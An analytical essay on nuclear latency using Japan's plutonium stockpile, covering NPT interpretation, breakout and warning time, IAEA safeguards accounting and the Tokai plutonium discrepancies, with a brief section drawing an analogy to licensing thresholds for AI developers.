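# Nuclear latency under full safeguards compliance: Japan's plutonium and the question it poses for licensing AI developers

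## Nuclear latency and why it can be lawful

Nuclear latency is the condition of a state that has the material, plants and expertise to make nuclear weapons but has not made any. Japan is the usual example. It owned about 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium at the end of 2025, 9.9 tonnes of it in Japan and the rest in Britain and France, according to its Cabinet Office's *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment scholars Levite and Dalton (2026) explain in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, uses a deliberately cautious planning figure of 8 kg of plutonium for a first weapon. By that figure, the whole stock corresponds to about 5,500 weapons and the part in Japan to more than 1,200.

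The inspectors know about this plutonium and have no complaint. In June 2026 the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in Japan had remained in peaceful activities during the previous year, a finding it calls the "broader conclusion". In *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*, Japan's delegate Shimizu (2026) noted that Japan has received this conclusion every year since 2004 and called the country a "model state" of inspection. Japan can hold the plutonium and still comply because power stations and weapons use the same materials, and the treaty that bans the weapons allows states to hold the materials.

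### Two routes to weapons material

A nuclear weapon needs a core of highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Neither occurs naturally in usable form, so a state has to produce one of them, which is usually the hardest part of building a weapon.

Natural uranium consists almost entirely of two isotopes, which are forms of the same element with different masses. About 0.7% is uranium-235, the only one of the two that readily sustains a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235, today mostly by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Power reactors typically run on uranium with less than 5% uranium-235, some research reactors use 20%, and weapons use about 90%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026).

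Those percentages make reactor fuel look much further from a bomb than it is. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. At 5% enrichment there are 19, at 20% there are four, and at 90% there is one for every nine atoms of uranium-235. Most of the unwanted atoms have gone by the time the uranium is fit for a power station. John Carlson, an adviser to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, wrote just after the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran that uranium at 5% is around 70% of the way to weapons grade, and uranium just under 20% is 90% of the way. He adds in *"Peaceful" Nuclear Programs and the Problem of Nuclear Latency* that no current enrichment technology has a built-in barrier to further enrichment, and that centrifuge plants are especially easy to adapt.

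The plutonium route starts in a reactor, where some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. The plutonium remains in the spent fuel, mixed with intensely radioactive waste. Reprocessing chemically extracts it, along with the leftover uranium. The civil purpose is to reuse both as fuel. Manufacturers blend plutonium oxide with uranium oxide to make MOX (mixed-oxide) fuel, which suitable power reactors can burn. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission estimates that 1,000 kg of spent fuel can yield about 100 kg of MOX fuel and 130 kg of reprocessed uranium fuel, and presents this as a more efficient use of resources.

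An enrichment plant making power-station fuel never has to hold weapons-usable uranium, which would require further enrichment stages, whereas a reprocessing plant produces separated plutonium in its ordinary operation. The IAEA classes that plutonium as "unirradiated direct-use material", in the same group as fresh highly enriched uranium, until a reactor irradiates it again. This difference matters for Japan because a country that recycles plutonium and falls behind in burning it ends up with a stockpile without any decision to build a weapon.

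### What the treaty forbids and what it permits

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a device before 1 January 1967. Every other party, Japan included, joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Four articles of the text, which the UN's disarmament office publishes as UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, set the terms for these states:

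- Under Article II they promise not to receive nuclear weapons, not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them, and not to seek or accept help in making them.
- Under Article III they accept safeguards, meaning IAEA accounting, inspection and surveillance, on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The safeguards exist to verify that no one diverts this material to weapons, and they must not hamper a country's economic or technological development.
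- Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" of all parties to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, so long as they respect the ban on weapons.
- Article X lets a party leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It has to give three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council and state what those events are. It needs nobody's consent.

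The treaty does not define "manufacture" or "peaceful purposes", and it does not limit how much enriched uranium or plutonium a state may hold. The line between peaceful and military use is also blurred. The law article *What's Intent Got to Do With It?* points out that fuel for a naval reactor serves a military purpose but is not a weapon, so Articles I and II do not cover it. Levite and Dalton list activities that have few legitimate civil uses today, such as enriching uranium beyond 20% or casting plutonium metal, but no treaty rule bans them.

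William Foster, who led the American delegation in the negotiations, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee at the time that building a prototype device would count as manufacture, and so would making components that could only belong in one. He added that neither enriching uranium nor stockpiling fissionable material for a peaceful programme would violate Article II if the activity was under safeguards. In *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, a chapter from the mid-1990s, Weiss reports that historians of the negotiations generally accept Foster's criteria as authoritative, but doubts that every party to the treaty would. The treaty is particularly unclear about research. In 1975 Japan submitted a paper to the disarmament conference in Geneva arguing that the treaty did not explicitly prohibit weapons-oriented research short of producing a device. Weiss thinks the vague wording could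 allow a state to design a weapon without outside help, and that verifying a ban on such work would be virtually impossible.

Accounts differ on whether the drafters left this room on purpose. Levite and Dalton say they did, because many governments in the 1960s would renounce nuclear weapons only if they could keep an option for an extreme emergency. That meant being able to withdraw at short notice and use lawfully acquired plants and material to make weapons. One participant at a 2014 workshop in Washington, summarised in Pilat's *Exploring Nuclear Latency*, likewise argued that the treaty's tolerance of latency had been essential to its entry into force and wide acceptance. Carlson, by contrast, writes that the negotiators did not adequately foresee the problem or deal with it properly.

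Foster's testimony seems to settle the narrower point in favour of Levite and Dalton, since a negotiator who told a Senate committee that stockpiling was allowed had plainly considered it. But Carlson is right that the bargain assumed only the nuclear powers and a few advanced industrial states would have enrichment and reprocessing plants, and that inspectors would notice any misuse early enough for other governments to step in. British officials warned their American counterparts during the negotiations that centrifuges would undermine these assumptions, but the draft of Article IV stayed as it was.

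Carlson argues that parties should close the gap by reading Article II as though it covered preparation for manufacture, because a ban that applies only once a bomb is fully assembled has little practical value. On this reading, a state that enriches or reprocesses without a clear civil justification may already be taking a step in manufacture, even under inspection. This is a strong policy argument but a weaker legal one. A Soviet draft of September 1965 would have had states promise not to "prepare for the manufacture of nuclear weapons", and the negotiators had that wording in front of them when they adopted a text without it. Foster's assurance to the Senate also supports the narrower reading.

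Governments with an interest in the permissive reading defend it firmly. The Permanent Mission of Iran in Vienna (2026) claimed in May 2026 an inalienable right to a full national fuel cycle for peaceful purposes. Carlson replied to similar earlier Iranian claims that Article IV protects the use of nuclear energy and names no particular technology. That is correct, but it lets Iran's opponents argue only that Article IV does not expressly permit a national fuel cycle, not that it prohibits one.

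### Latency, hedging and breakout

Writers use "latency" and "hedging" loosely, sometimes interchangeably. In an earlier article, Levite introduced nuclear hedging as a national strategy between pursuing nuclear weapons and abandoning a weapons programme. Carlson distinguishes hedging from latency by intention and time frame. A latent state has acquired, under a peaceful programme, capabilities that could also be used to make weapons. It may have had no thought of weapons, or it may have wanted the capabilities in case its circumstances change in the distant future, but either way it would need some years to produce weapons. A hedging state has a deliberate policy of being able to build them within several weeks to a few years. This requires more than nuclear material, so Carlson expects a hedging state to be doing at least some work on weapon design and components, and on missiles or other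 means of delivery.

The two tests lead to different conclusions about Japan. Levite and Dalton estimate that Japan could likely develop nuclear weapons within months, a hedging time frame on Carlson's scale. They also find little public evidence of active plans for a weapons option, as one would expect of a merely latent state. Carlson considers it simplistic to describe Japan as a "screwdriver turn" from the bomb, because doing so overlooks weapon design, delivery systems and a long-standing national commitment against nuclear arms. But he notes that some Japanese politicians have spoken of keeping fuel-cycle plants to preserve a weapons option.

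Levite and Dalton go further than Carlson and reserve "latency" for capability that a state has accumulated without intending a weapons option. That makes the word hard to apply, since an outsider would have to know the state's intention before using it. The participants in Pilat's workshop recognised that intentions cannot be inferred from latency alone. The word is more useful if it refers to the capability, whatever the motive, and "hedging" is used for a policy of keeping the weapons option open.

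Motive is hard to see from outside. Carlson lists warning signs that include fuel-cycle plants out of proportion to a country's power programme, plutonium stocks beyond its actual fuel needs, illicit purchases, a poor record with inspectors, and a location in a tense region. Japan shows some of these signs, since it consumed none of its separated plutonium in 2025 and is near a nuclear-armed North Korea. But it has also accepted the IAEA's most extensive form of inspection and has a clean record under it. Carlson concedes that the only visible sign of hedging may be an enrichment or reprocessing programme with no clear civil justification, and governments can disagree for a long time about whether a justification is clear.

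Breakout is the use of lawfully held capability, openly or in secret, to do what the rules prohibit. Breakout time is the time between the decision to break out and the prohibited result. In nuclear agreements that result is usually enough material for one weapon, so breakout time excludes the time needed to build the bomb and fit it to a missile, as the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* stresses. The 2015 agreement with Iran was designed to keep the country's breakout time at one year or more for at least ten years by restricting its enrichment capacity and its stock of enriched uranium. After the United States left the agreement and Iran exceeded its limits, the breakout time fell sharply, and in March 2022 an American official put it at as little as one week, according to the Congressional Research Service.

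This measure is close to useless for Japan because it estimates how long a state would take to produce material that Japan already has. The more relevant question is how long Japan would take to turn its existing plutonium into a working weapon. That depends on skills and preparations that no one can calculate from a plant's capacity.

Other governments care less about breakout time than about warning time, the part of the breakout that remains after they detect it. If detection takes a month, a year-long breakout leaves them eleven months to negotiate, impose sanctions or use force, but a week-long breakout is over before they detect it. Carlson calculated that an enrichment plant on the scale Iran had spoken of building could produce material for a weapon in as little as two days. Even immediate detection might then come too late, because governments need time to confer. They might also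 spend those two days arguing over whether Iran had broken any rule, since the treaty does not forbid highly enriched uranium as such.

Carlson calls the resulting danger "safeguarded proliferation". A state declares everything, admits the inspectors and passes each inspection honestly, but keeps the ability to use the same plants and material for weapons if it ever decides to. Until recently, he says, treaty members that sought weapons did so through secret programmes with little or no link to their declared plants. The remedy was to look harder for secret plants, but safeguarded proliferation doesn't need any. Carlson proposes putting enrichment and reprocessing under multinational control, because a country's intentions can change long after others have approved its plants.

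### The same question for AI developers

A licensing regime for artificial intelligence could produce a similar position. Suppose several companies may develop the most advanced AI systems under common rules and inspection, and the rules set a threshold that none of them may reach. It could be a capability threshold, meaning a level of skill at some dangerous task that evaluators test for, or a limit on an input such as training compute, the total calculation used to produce a model. Training produces model weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds to its input. Anyone who has the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model or train it further. A developer whose best model sat just below the threshold would have the weights, chips and staff to continue, and would have broken no rule. May it lawfully stay one training run short of the threshold, or should the licensed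 ceiling, the highest level a developer may hold, be set well below the threshold so that others have time to respond?

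## What inspectors verify, and what compliance leaves open

How far a ceiling should lie below a threshold depends on how reliably and how soon outsiders would notice someone crossing it. The IAEA has worked on the nuclear version of this problem since 1969, when it first inspected a reprocessing plant, at West Valley in New York State. Ehinger and Johnson (2009), in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, call Japan's Rokkasho plant the largest challenge the agency had faced. The plant has a planned capacity of 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, about eight times that of the older Japanese plant at Tokai.

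Inspectors can establish with fair confidence that the plutonium Japan declares is still in civil use. They would have much more trouble detecting a small loss from a large plant in full operation. Their job does not include judging whether Japan should own so much plutonium.

### From declaration to conclusion

Safeguards at a plutonium plant begin with a declaration by the government. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022 edition), the government must describe the plant and its layout, the form, quantity and flow of the nuclear material, and the procedures for keeping track of that material. The government must provide preliminary information as soon as it decides to build the plant.

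Inspectors then compare the drawings with the building, ideally before radioactive material makes much of it inaccessible. At Rokkasho they identified just under 100 of the operator's hundreds of tanks as relevant to safeguards and took part in calibrating them. They could not check every relevant design feature, so they checked the most important ones fully and sampled the rest. Commissioning revealed a serious fault in the tank where the operator takes the first accurate measurement of dissolved fuel. Air bubbles collected under stabilising sheaths and distorted the pressure readings. The operator cut the sheaths away at the IAEA's request.

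To account for nuclear material, the operator divides the plant into material balance areas, which are zones where it can measure all the material that enters, leaves and is held inside. In a reprocessing plant, one area typically covers chopping and dissolving the spent fuel, and another covers chemical separation. The operator keeps a separate ledger for each area.

Every entry in the plutonium accounts depends on a measurement. For a liquid, the operator works out the volume in a calibrated tank and multiplies it by the plutonium concentration in a sample. Inspectors make some measurements of their own and send samples to an IAEA laboratory. Where there isn't enough space or money for separate equipment, they use the operator's instruments and take precautions against false readings.

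Seals and cameras monitor material when no inspector is present. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container, and a camera shows whether anyone has moved it. If neither shows a problem, inspectors can rely on an earlier measurement instead of repeating it. The international experts who advised on large plants between 1988 and 1992 recommended two such systems for material that is hard to reach, so that inspectors would not have to measure it again.

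About once a year, the operator takes a physical inventory. It moves as much material as possible into tanks and containers where it can be measured, then adds up the amounts. Inspectors verify the result and compare it with the accounting records. They also make checks between inventories. At Tokai, these took place every month while the plant was running, and an inspector was present on each of the three daily shifts.

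Finally, the IAEA checks whether measurement error can explain any gap between the recorded inventory and the physical count. It considers the result alongside the inspection findings and its other information about the country, and issues a conclusion about that country once a year. The IAEA aims for "credible" assurance and accepts that it cannot provide absolute assurance.

### How much plutonium, and how soon

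The IAEA calls its 8 kg planning figure for plutonium a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear weapon, allowing for losses during manufacture. At each plant, the IAEA aims to be able to conclude that nobody has diverted that much, either at once or in small amounts over an accounting period.

Some critics think 8 kg is far too high. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, recalls a proposal by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, to cut the figure to about an eighth. The group estimated that a technically advanced state could make a small weapon with 1 kg. Slides published by Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) still call the IAEA's quantities "overly generous". A lower figure would make all the detection problems described below harder.

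Two further planning figures concern speed. Conversion time is how long a state would need to turn nuclear material into finished metal components for a weapon. The timeliness goal is how soon after a diversion inspectors aim to detect it, and it determines how often they check. The conversion times in the table come from the 2022 glossary, and the timeliness goals come from an earlier edition, as quoted by Cochran.

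| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Unirradiated plutonium oxide, nitrate or MOX | 8 kg | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Most of Japan's separated plutonium is oxide powder or MOX fuel, which the IAEA estimates a state could convert into metal weapon components in one to three weeks. If a state took 8 kg the day after an inspection and inspectors discovered the loss a month later, the state would already have had the components for nine to 23 days, and other governments would have had no warning before it made them. If the state took the plutonium just before an inspection, other governments would have one to three weeks of warning, but a state that planned ahead would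 be unlikely to choose that moment.

Cochran finds the one-month goal puzzling because it is longer than any cautious estimate of the conversion time, yet too short for diplomacy. Even if inspectors noticed the diversion at once, one to three weeks would not be enough for the IAEA's staff to report to its Board of Governors and the Board to go to the UN Security Council, let alone for pressure to work. More frequent inspections would fix only late detection. Carlson extends the warning about fast enrichment plants to stocks of separated plutonium, if the state has prepared in advance.

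The IAEA's conversion time of one to three weeks assumes that a state already has the workshops, has tested the process with substitute materials, and has built and tested all the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. It also leaves out transport and final assembly. A state that had done none of this preparation would need longer, so the figure is a planning assumption and not an estimate for Japan.

The assumption also explains why, according to the text that Cochran quotes, the IAEA may accept longer timeliness goals in a state where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities. Japan is such a state. The reasoning is that a quick conversion requires hidden workshops, and the IAEA has concluded that there are probably none. The rule is a sensible way to save effort, but if the IAEA is wrong about hidden workshops, it would also take longer to discover missing plutonium.

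### What measurement alone can detect

The gap between the book and the physical count has a name, material unaccounted for, or MUF. For a given zone and period,

MUF = beginning inventory + additions − removals − ending inventory.

If a plant starts with 500 kg, receives 700 kg, ships 690 kg and then finds 507 kg, its material unaccounted for (MUF) is 3 kg. MUF is positive when the operator finds less material than its records show, and negative when it finds more. For countable items such as fuel assemblies, MUF should be zero, and any other figure needs to be investigated. Liquids and powders cannot be measured exactly, and some material always clings to the equipment, so even an honest operator will have a MUF other than zero.

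Inspectors therefore have to decide whether a gap is too large for measurement error to explain. An illustrative plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, roughly the scale of Rokkasho, and measures its annual balance with an error of 1% of that amount. The standard error, the typical gap that measurement error alone produces, is 80 kg.

If inspectors accept a false alarm in 5% of years when nothing is missing, they set the alarm at 1.645 standard errors, or about 132 kg. A real loss of 132 kg would trigger it only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. For a 95% chance of an alarm, the loss has to be twice as large, about 3.3 standard errors or 264 kg, which is 33 significant quantities. A loss of 8 kg would trigger the alarm about 6% of the time, compared with 5% when nothing is missing.

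Closing the balance every month makes smaller losses detectable. About 667 kg then passes through the plant in each period, so the standard error falls to 6.7 kg and the detectable loss falls to about 22 kg per month, which is still nearly three significant quantities. Monthly closing also means twelve tests a year. With a 5% false-alarm rate on each, a plant that diverted nothing would have about a 46% chance of at least one false alarm a year.

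A patient diverter could take less than the detectable amount each month. Whether the yearly total would reveal the diversion depends on the kind of measurement error. Random errors partly cancel out, so the sum of twelve monthly balances would have a standard error of about 23 kg, and inspectors could expect to detect a yearly loss of about 76 kg. But if someone has calibrated a tank wrongly, the same error recurs every month. If all the error were of this kind, the detectable yearly loss would again be 264 kg. The example also makes the plant's monthly balances look more precise than they would be, because a real balance includes errors in measuring what is in the tanks and pipes at the start and end of each month, and shortening the period does not reduce those errors.

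The 1% error is realistic because it is what the IAEA expects when a plutonium reprocessing plant closes its material balance, compared with 0.5% for a plant that makes plutonium fuel and 0.2% for uranium enrichment. The agency derived these values from operating experience in the 1970s and considers them achievable in normal conditions. Halving the error would halve the detectable loss in the annual example to 132 kg. Detecting a loss of 8 kg with the same confidence would require an error of about 0.03%.

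Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reached a similar conclusion in 1990. According to *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*, he found that technical and political obstacles kept the IAEA from meeting its detection goals at large plutonium plants, and argued that the goals were a reasonable test of whether safeguards worked. The advisory group that proposed the figures in 1977 had offered them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements, according to Cochran. Even so, inspectors who aim to detect the diversion of 8 kg but can measure only to within a few hundred kilograms must get most of their assurance from something other than material accounting.

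Near-real-time accountancy lets inspectors draw up a material balance while the plant is running. The operator keeps current data on the contents of each vessel, with an estimate of the error, and shares them with the inspectors. The IAEA began using this method at Tokai in 1991, after 13 years of study. Ehinger and Johnson report that it gave inspectors an earlier view of the monthly material unaccounted for (MUF), but that the results needed regular interpretation and follow-up. The operator lacked reliable figures for its own measurement errors, and some of the plutonium was in pipes, pumps and evaporators where nobody could measure it directly.

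Containment and surveillance can catch a theft that is small enough to hide inside the measurement error, because the thief still has to get the plutonium out of the building, past the seals and cameras, and keep the tank levels consistent with the declared operations. At a small reprocessing plant in Karlsruhe, Germany, which closed in 1990, inspectors checked the operator's declarations against readings they copied from paper chart recorders on 25 tanks. Ehinger and Johnson believe that falsifying all those charts consistently would have taken great effort.

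These measures probably make a secret diversion much harder than the calculation suggests, but it is difficult to say how much harder. Inspectors at Rokkasho did not always manage to keep an unbroken record of the features they had verified, and some of the pipework would be very hard to check again. A few lines of arithmetic can convert a measurement error into a probability of detection, but the chance that a camera or an alert inspector would catch a diversion depends on how it is carried out.

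### Two discrepancies at Tokai

Japan's plants have twice had plutonium discrepancies large enough to cause public concern. In one case, Japanese officials admitted in May 1994, under pressure from an American group, that about 70 kg of plutonium had built up as dust inside 17 glove boxes (sealed cabinets with built-in gloves for handling material) on a fuel production line at Tokai. A spokesman for the operator said it had never expected so much plutonium to stick there, according to Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994).

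Seventy kilograms is almost nine significant quantities. The officials attributed it to hold-up, meaning material that stays in and around the equipment. This is plausible, since powder sticks to surfaces, but hard to check. Operators mostly estimate hold-up from models of the equipment, with larger errors than for ordinary measurements, and may recover some of it only when they clean or dismantle the plant. Finding the dust explained where the plutonium had gone, but could not by itself prove that every kilogram was there.

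The other case concerned the Tokai reprocessing plant and took longer. In January 2003 the government announced that since 1977 the plant had extracted 206 kg less plutonium than it should have. This was a shipper/receiver difference, which is not the same as MUF. Power companies had calculated how much plutonium their spent fuel contained from the way the reactors had run, the plant had measured how much arrived in its input tank, and the differences had added up to 206 kg.

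The IAEA helped expose the problem. It agreed with Japan in 1996 to take random samples of the plant's liquid waste, and by 1998 the samples showed that the operator's declarations were wrong, according to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*. In January 2003 the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, said the IAEA remained confident that nobody had diverted any material.

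On 1 April 2003 the Japanese science ministry accounted for most of the difference in MEXT's *核燃料サイクル開発機構 東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況* (2003), a paper on improvements to the plant's accounting. It broke down the 206 kg as follows:

- 106 kg had gone into high-level waste with undissolved residue, by a route that bypassed the input tank.
- 29 kg had decayed radioactively before the plant measured the fuel.
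- 12 kg had stuck to the metal tubes that hold the fuel, which the plant discards. A new neutron detector, developed with Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, helped to establish this.
- 59 kg remained unexplained.

The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) reported that the plant had extracted 6.9 tonnes of plutonium in all. The original shortfall was therefore about 3% of that total. MEXT put the remaining 59 kg at about 0.9% of the plutonium processed, judged this reasonable given the errors in measurement and calculation, and said that the IAEA had confirmed the corrected figure. The ministry conceded that the correction had taken too long.

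The explanation is convincing but incomplete. Most of the shortfall had physical causes that the operator and the IAEA could check, and the remaining 59 kg is about what one would expect from a plant of this kind. But 59 kg is more than seven significant quantities, and the accounts alone could not show that none of it had left the plant. MEXT cited the seals, cameras and inspections as further grounds for the IAEA's view that there was no risk of diversion.

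The latest figures are much smaller. For 2025, Japan's Cabinet Office lists a MUF of minus 3.2 kg at the reprocessing facilities and plus 0.5 kg at the fuel fabrication facility. Unlike the IAEA, it marks decreases in the stock as negative, and it warns that its notation may differ from standard accounting practice. So the reprocessing facilities had 3.2 kg less plutonium than their books showed, and the fuel facility had 0.5 kg more. According to the Cabinet Office's notes, such differences can arise from measurement errors or from plutonium sticking to equipment.

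Both figures are below one significant quantity, in facilities that each hold nearly four tonnes of plutonium. They are reassuring about the stored plutonium, but they are little evidence of how well the accounts would work at a large plant in operation. Tokai is closing down, Rokkasho has not yet opened, and in 2025 nobody in Japan separated any plutonium or used any to make fuel. Inspectors verify stored material mainly with seals and item counts. Even so, Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority records 1,954 person-days of national inspections in 2025, including 717 at reprocessing facilities.

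### The additional protocol and the broader conclusion

Careful accounting at declared plants cannot detect a plant that a government has kept secret. In the early 1990s the IAEA discovered undeclared material and activities in some states that had accepted safeguards on all their nuclear material, and it began to ask whether declarations were complete as well as correct. This led to the additional protocol, for which the IAEA adopted a model text in 1997. A state that accepts an additional protocol gives inspectors access to more places and more information, for example about uranium mines, fuel-cycle research and exports of specialised equipment. The IAEA calls visits under these wider rights "complementary access", and it made 25 of them in Japan in 2025.

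The protocol allows the IAEA to draw the broader conclusion. The agency does so if, after reviewing all the information it has, it finds no indication that anyone has diverted declared material, misused a declared plant, or kept nuclear material or activities secret. The IAEA's June 2026 conclusion for Japan covers only material in Japan, not the larger share of its plutonium held abroad.

Not every state with an additional protocol receives the broader conclusion. At the same June meeting, the European Union's *EU Statement Agenda Item 5c* (2026) said that 75 states had it and that the IAEA was still evaluating 63 others. For 61 states with the protocol, the agency could conclude only that declared material remained in peaceful use in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

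The IAEA can also decline to draw a conclusion. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) records that the agency could not draw one for 2025 about the previously declared material in Iran that it had been unable to verify, including 440 kg of highly enriched uranium. Japan's clean result therefore reflects an actual check, in which inspectors had access, looked for the warning signs and found none.

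A state for which the IAEA has drawn the broader conclusion also gets fewer routine inspections. At ordinary power reactors, for example, inspections fall from four a year to one, according to Nuclear Policy 101. The IAEA calls this "integrated safeguards" and justifies it by the evidence that the state has no secret plants that could process diverted material.

### What the conclusion does not assess

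The broader conclusion is about what happened to nuclear material during the past year, not how much there is. In 2025 the plutonium held in Japan rose from 8.6 to 9.9 tonnes when a shipment of MOX fuel arrived from France. The increase alone equals about 160 significant quantities. Japan declared the added plutonium, inspectors could account for it, and the broader conclusion was the same as the year before.

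The IAEA does not decide whether a country has a good civil reason for its plutonium. It does consider technical capability when it plans inspections, working out each state's plausible routes to one significant quantity of weapons-usable metal in order to decide where to look. A country with many short routes can still receive the same safeguards conclusion as a country with none. The analysis covers only the steps up to obtaining the metal, so it does not show how quickly a particular state could have a working weapon.

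The agency states that when it analyses these routes, it does not judge whether a state intends to follow one. Even if it did, a finding about a state's intentions in 2025 could not bind a government that took office in 2027.

James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks inspectors are right not to judge a state's intentions. In *The Problem with Nuclear Mind Reading* (2009), he argues that the IAEA as an institution gives weight to intentions even though its inspectors do not and cannot assess them. Debates about enforcement then become arguments over ambiguous activities that nobody can settle, which makes decisive action less likely. A government that has broken the rules can always offer an innocent explanation, but the explanation does not matter if the rules concern only what the government did.

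Safeguards agreements define diversion as removing nuclear material from peaceful activities for weapons "or for purposes unknown", so inspectors who find 8 kg of plutonium missing do not have to prove that anyone wanted a bomb.

*Acheson-Lilienthal Already Said It* (Acton 2009), a blog post about the article, traces the idea to the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy. The plan would have prohibited national uranium mines, reactors and separation plants. Its drafters thought this would greatly help inspectors because "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal". Any national separation plant an inspector found would have been a violation, whatever its owner said it was for.

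That advantage depends on a prohibition that the NPT does not contain. Acton's article also addresses only whether it matters why a state has broken its obligations, and Japan has not broken its obligations. If governments look only at prohibited acts, they have no basis for objecting to a latent state until it breaks out, when they may have only weeks to respond.

Carlson therefore wants governments to assess a nuclear programme's purpose while it still complies. In this view, outsiders can judge motive better than people suppose, because they can check for warning signs such as surplus plutonium. Other facts can count in a country's favour. Carlson thinks Japan's alliance with the United States reduces its motive for acquiring weapons and, through American oversight, its opportunity.

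Acton's argument is more persuasive for inspections and for responding to a violation, where a dispute about motives mainly helps the violator. Carlson's is more persuasive for deciding in advance which plants and stocks to accept. The two overlap more than they seem to, because several of Carlson's signs of motive could become rules about conduct. For example, a limit on plutonium in excess of fuel needs would apply to every state, and inspectors could check stocks against it without judging intentions. But "needs" would be hard to define, because a government can plan to burn any amount of plutonium in reactors it has yet to build or restart, and someone would still have to decide whether to believe the plan.

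## Japan's plutonium: how it accumulated and where it is

Japan has planned to fuel reactors with plutonium since the 1950s. Its power companies sent spent fuel for reprocessing on a schedule that depended on their contracts and on how much room was left in their storage pools. The reactors meant to burn the plutonium came decades late or not at all, so the plutonium accumulated.

### Reactors that came late or never

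Japan originally planned to use the plutonium in fast breeders, reactors that run on plutonium and produce more of it than they consume by converting uranium-238. Ordinary reactors get most of their energy from the scarce uranium-235, so breeders could in principle extract dozens of times more energy from the same ore. That appealed to Japan, which imports nearly all its fuel. But a large breeder needs tonnes of plutonium to start up, so Japan had to begin reprocessing ordinary spent fuel years before the breeders were ready.

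Japan built only one sizeable breeder reactor, the prototype Monju in Fukui prefecture, which first sustained a chain reaction in April 1994. In December 1995 some of its sodium coolant leaked and caught fire, and the operator hid video footage of the damage. Monju restarted in May 2010, but that August a fuel-handling device weighing about three tonnes fell into the reactor vessel. It never ran again, and the government decided in December 2016 to dismantle it. A much smaller experimental reactor, Joyo, has been idle since 2007. Its operator postponed the restart for a second time in April 2026 because the nuclear regulator wanted more geological data, according to Jiji Press' *JAEA Postpones Restart of Fast Reactor Joyo Again*.

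Japan's ordinary reactors kept discharging spent fuel. The Tokai plant could reprocess only a small part of it, so in the late 1970s the power companies signed large contracts with reprocessors in Britain and France. The companies eventually shipped about 7,100 tonnes of spent fuel to Europe. The contracts freed space in storage pools in Japan and helped pay for new plants at Sellafield and La Hague. The European reprocessors separated the plutonium when the fuel's turn came, whether or not Japan had a reactor that could use it.

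With the breeders delayed, the companies turned to burning MOX fuel in ordinary reactors. In 1997 they planned to do this in 16 to 18 reactors by 2010, but two scandals delayed the plan for most of the following decade. In 1999 it emerged that staff at Sellafield had falsified inspection data for MOX fuel delivered to the Takahama power station. In 2002 Tokyo Electric admitted that it had concealed faults in its reactors, and local governors withdrew their consent to MOX. The first commercial reactor began burning MOX only in late 2009. By the time of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, four reactors had done so, including one at Fukushima.

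The Fukushima accident led to the shutdown of all of Japan's reactors. It also ended MOX production in Britain, because the Sellafield plant depended almost entirely on Japanese orders and the authorities decided in August 2011 to close it. Nearly half of Japan's plutonium is in Britain, which now has no plant to turn it into fuel.

### The dispute over Tokai

The United States could have prevented much of this accumulation, and it tried to in 1977. Most of Japan's reactor fuel came from America, and the two countries' nuclear agreement barred Japan from reprocessing it until Washington agreed that safeguards at the plant would be effective. In 1974 India had exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In April 1977, when the Tokai plant was a few months from starting up, President Jimmy Carter indefinitely deferred commercial reprocessing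 in the United States and pressed other governments to hold back too.

Japan objected strongly. It had ratified the NPT only the year before, on the understanding that members would have full use of civil nuclear technology, and it saw that West Germany could reprocess American fuel without asking permission. In September 1977 the two governments agreed that Tokai could process up to 99 tonnes of American-origin fuel over two years. In return, Japan put off building a plant to make pure plutonium oxide. It later adopted "co-conversion", in which the operator mixes the plutonium solution with uranium solution before turning the mixture into powder.

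This is why most of the plutonium in Japan today is MOX powder. The concession achieved less than American negotiators had hoped, because anyone who can reprocess spent fuel can also separate plutonium from fresh MOX, which is far less radioactive. The IAEA assumes that MOX and pure plutonium oxide take the same time to convert into weapon components.

The two governments extended the Tokai arrangement several times, then replaced it with a new agreement that entered into force in July 1988. The United States consented in advance, for 30 years, to reprocessing at agreed plants in Japan and to shipments of spent fuel to Britain and France, so Japan no longer had to ask each time. The United States kept the right to suspend its consent in exceptional cases, such as a significantly greater risk of proliferation. The initial term ended in July 2018. The agreement has continued automatically since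 then, and either government can end it on six months' notice.

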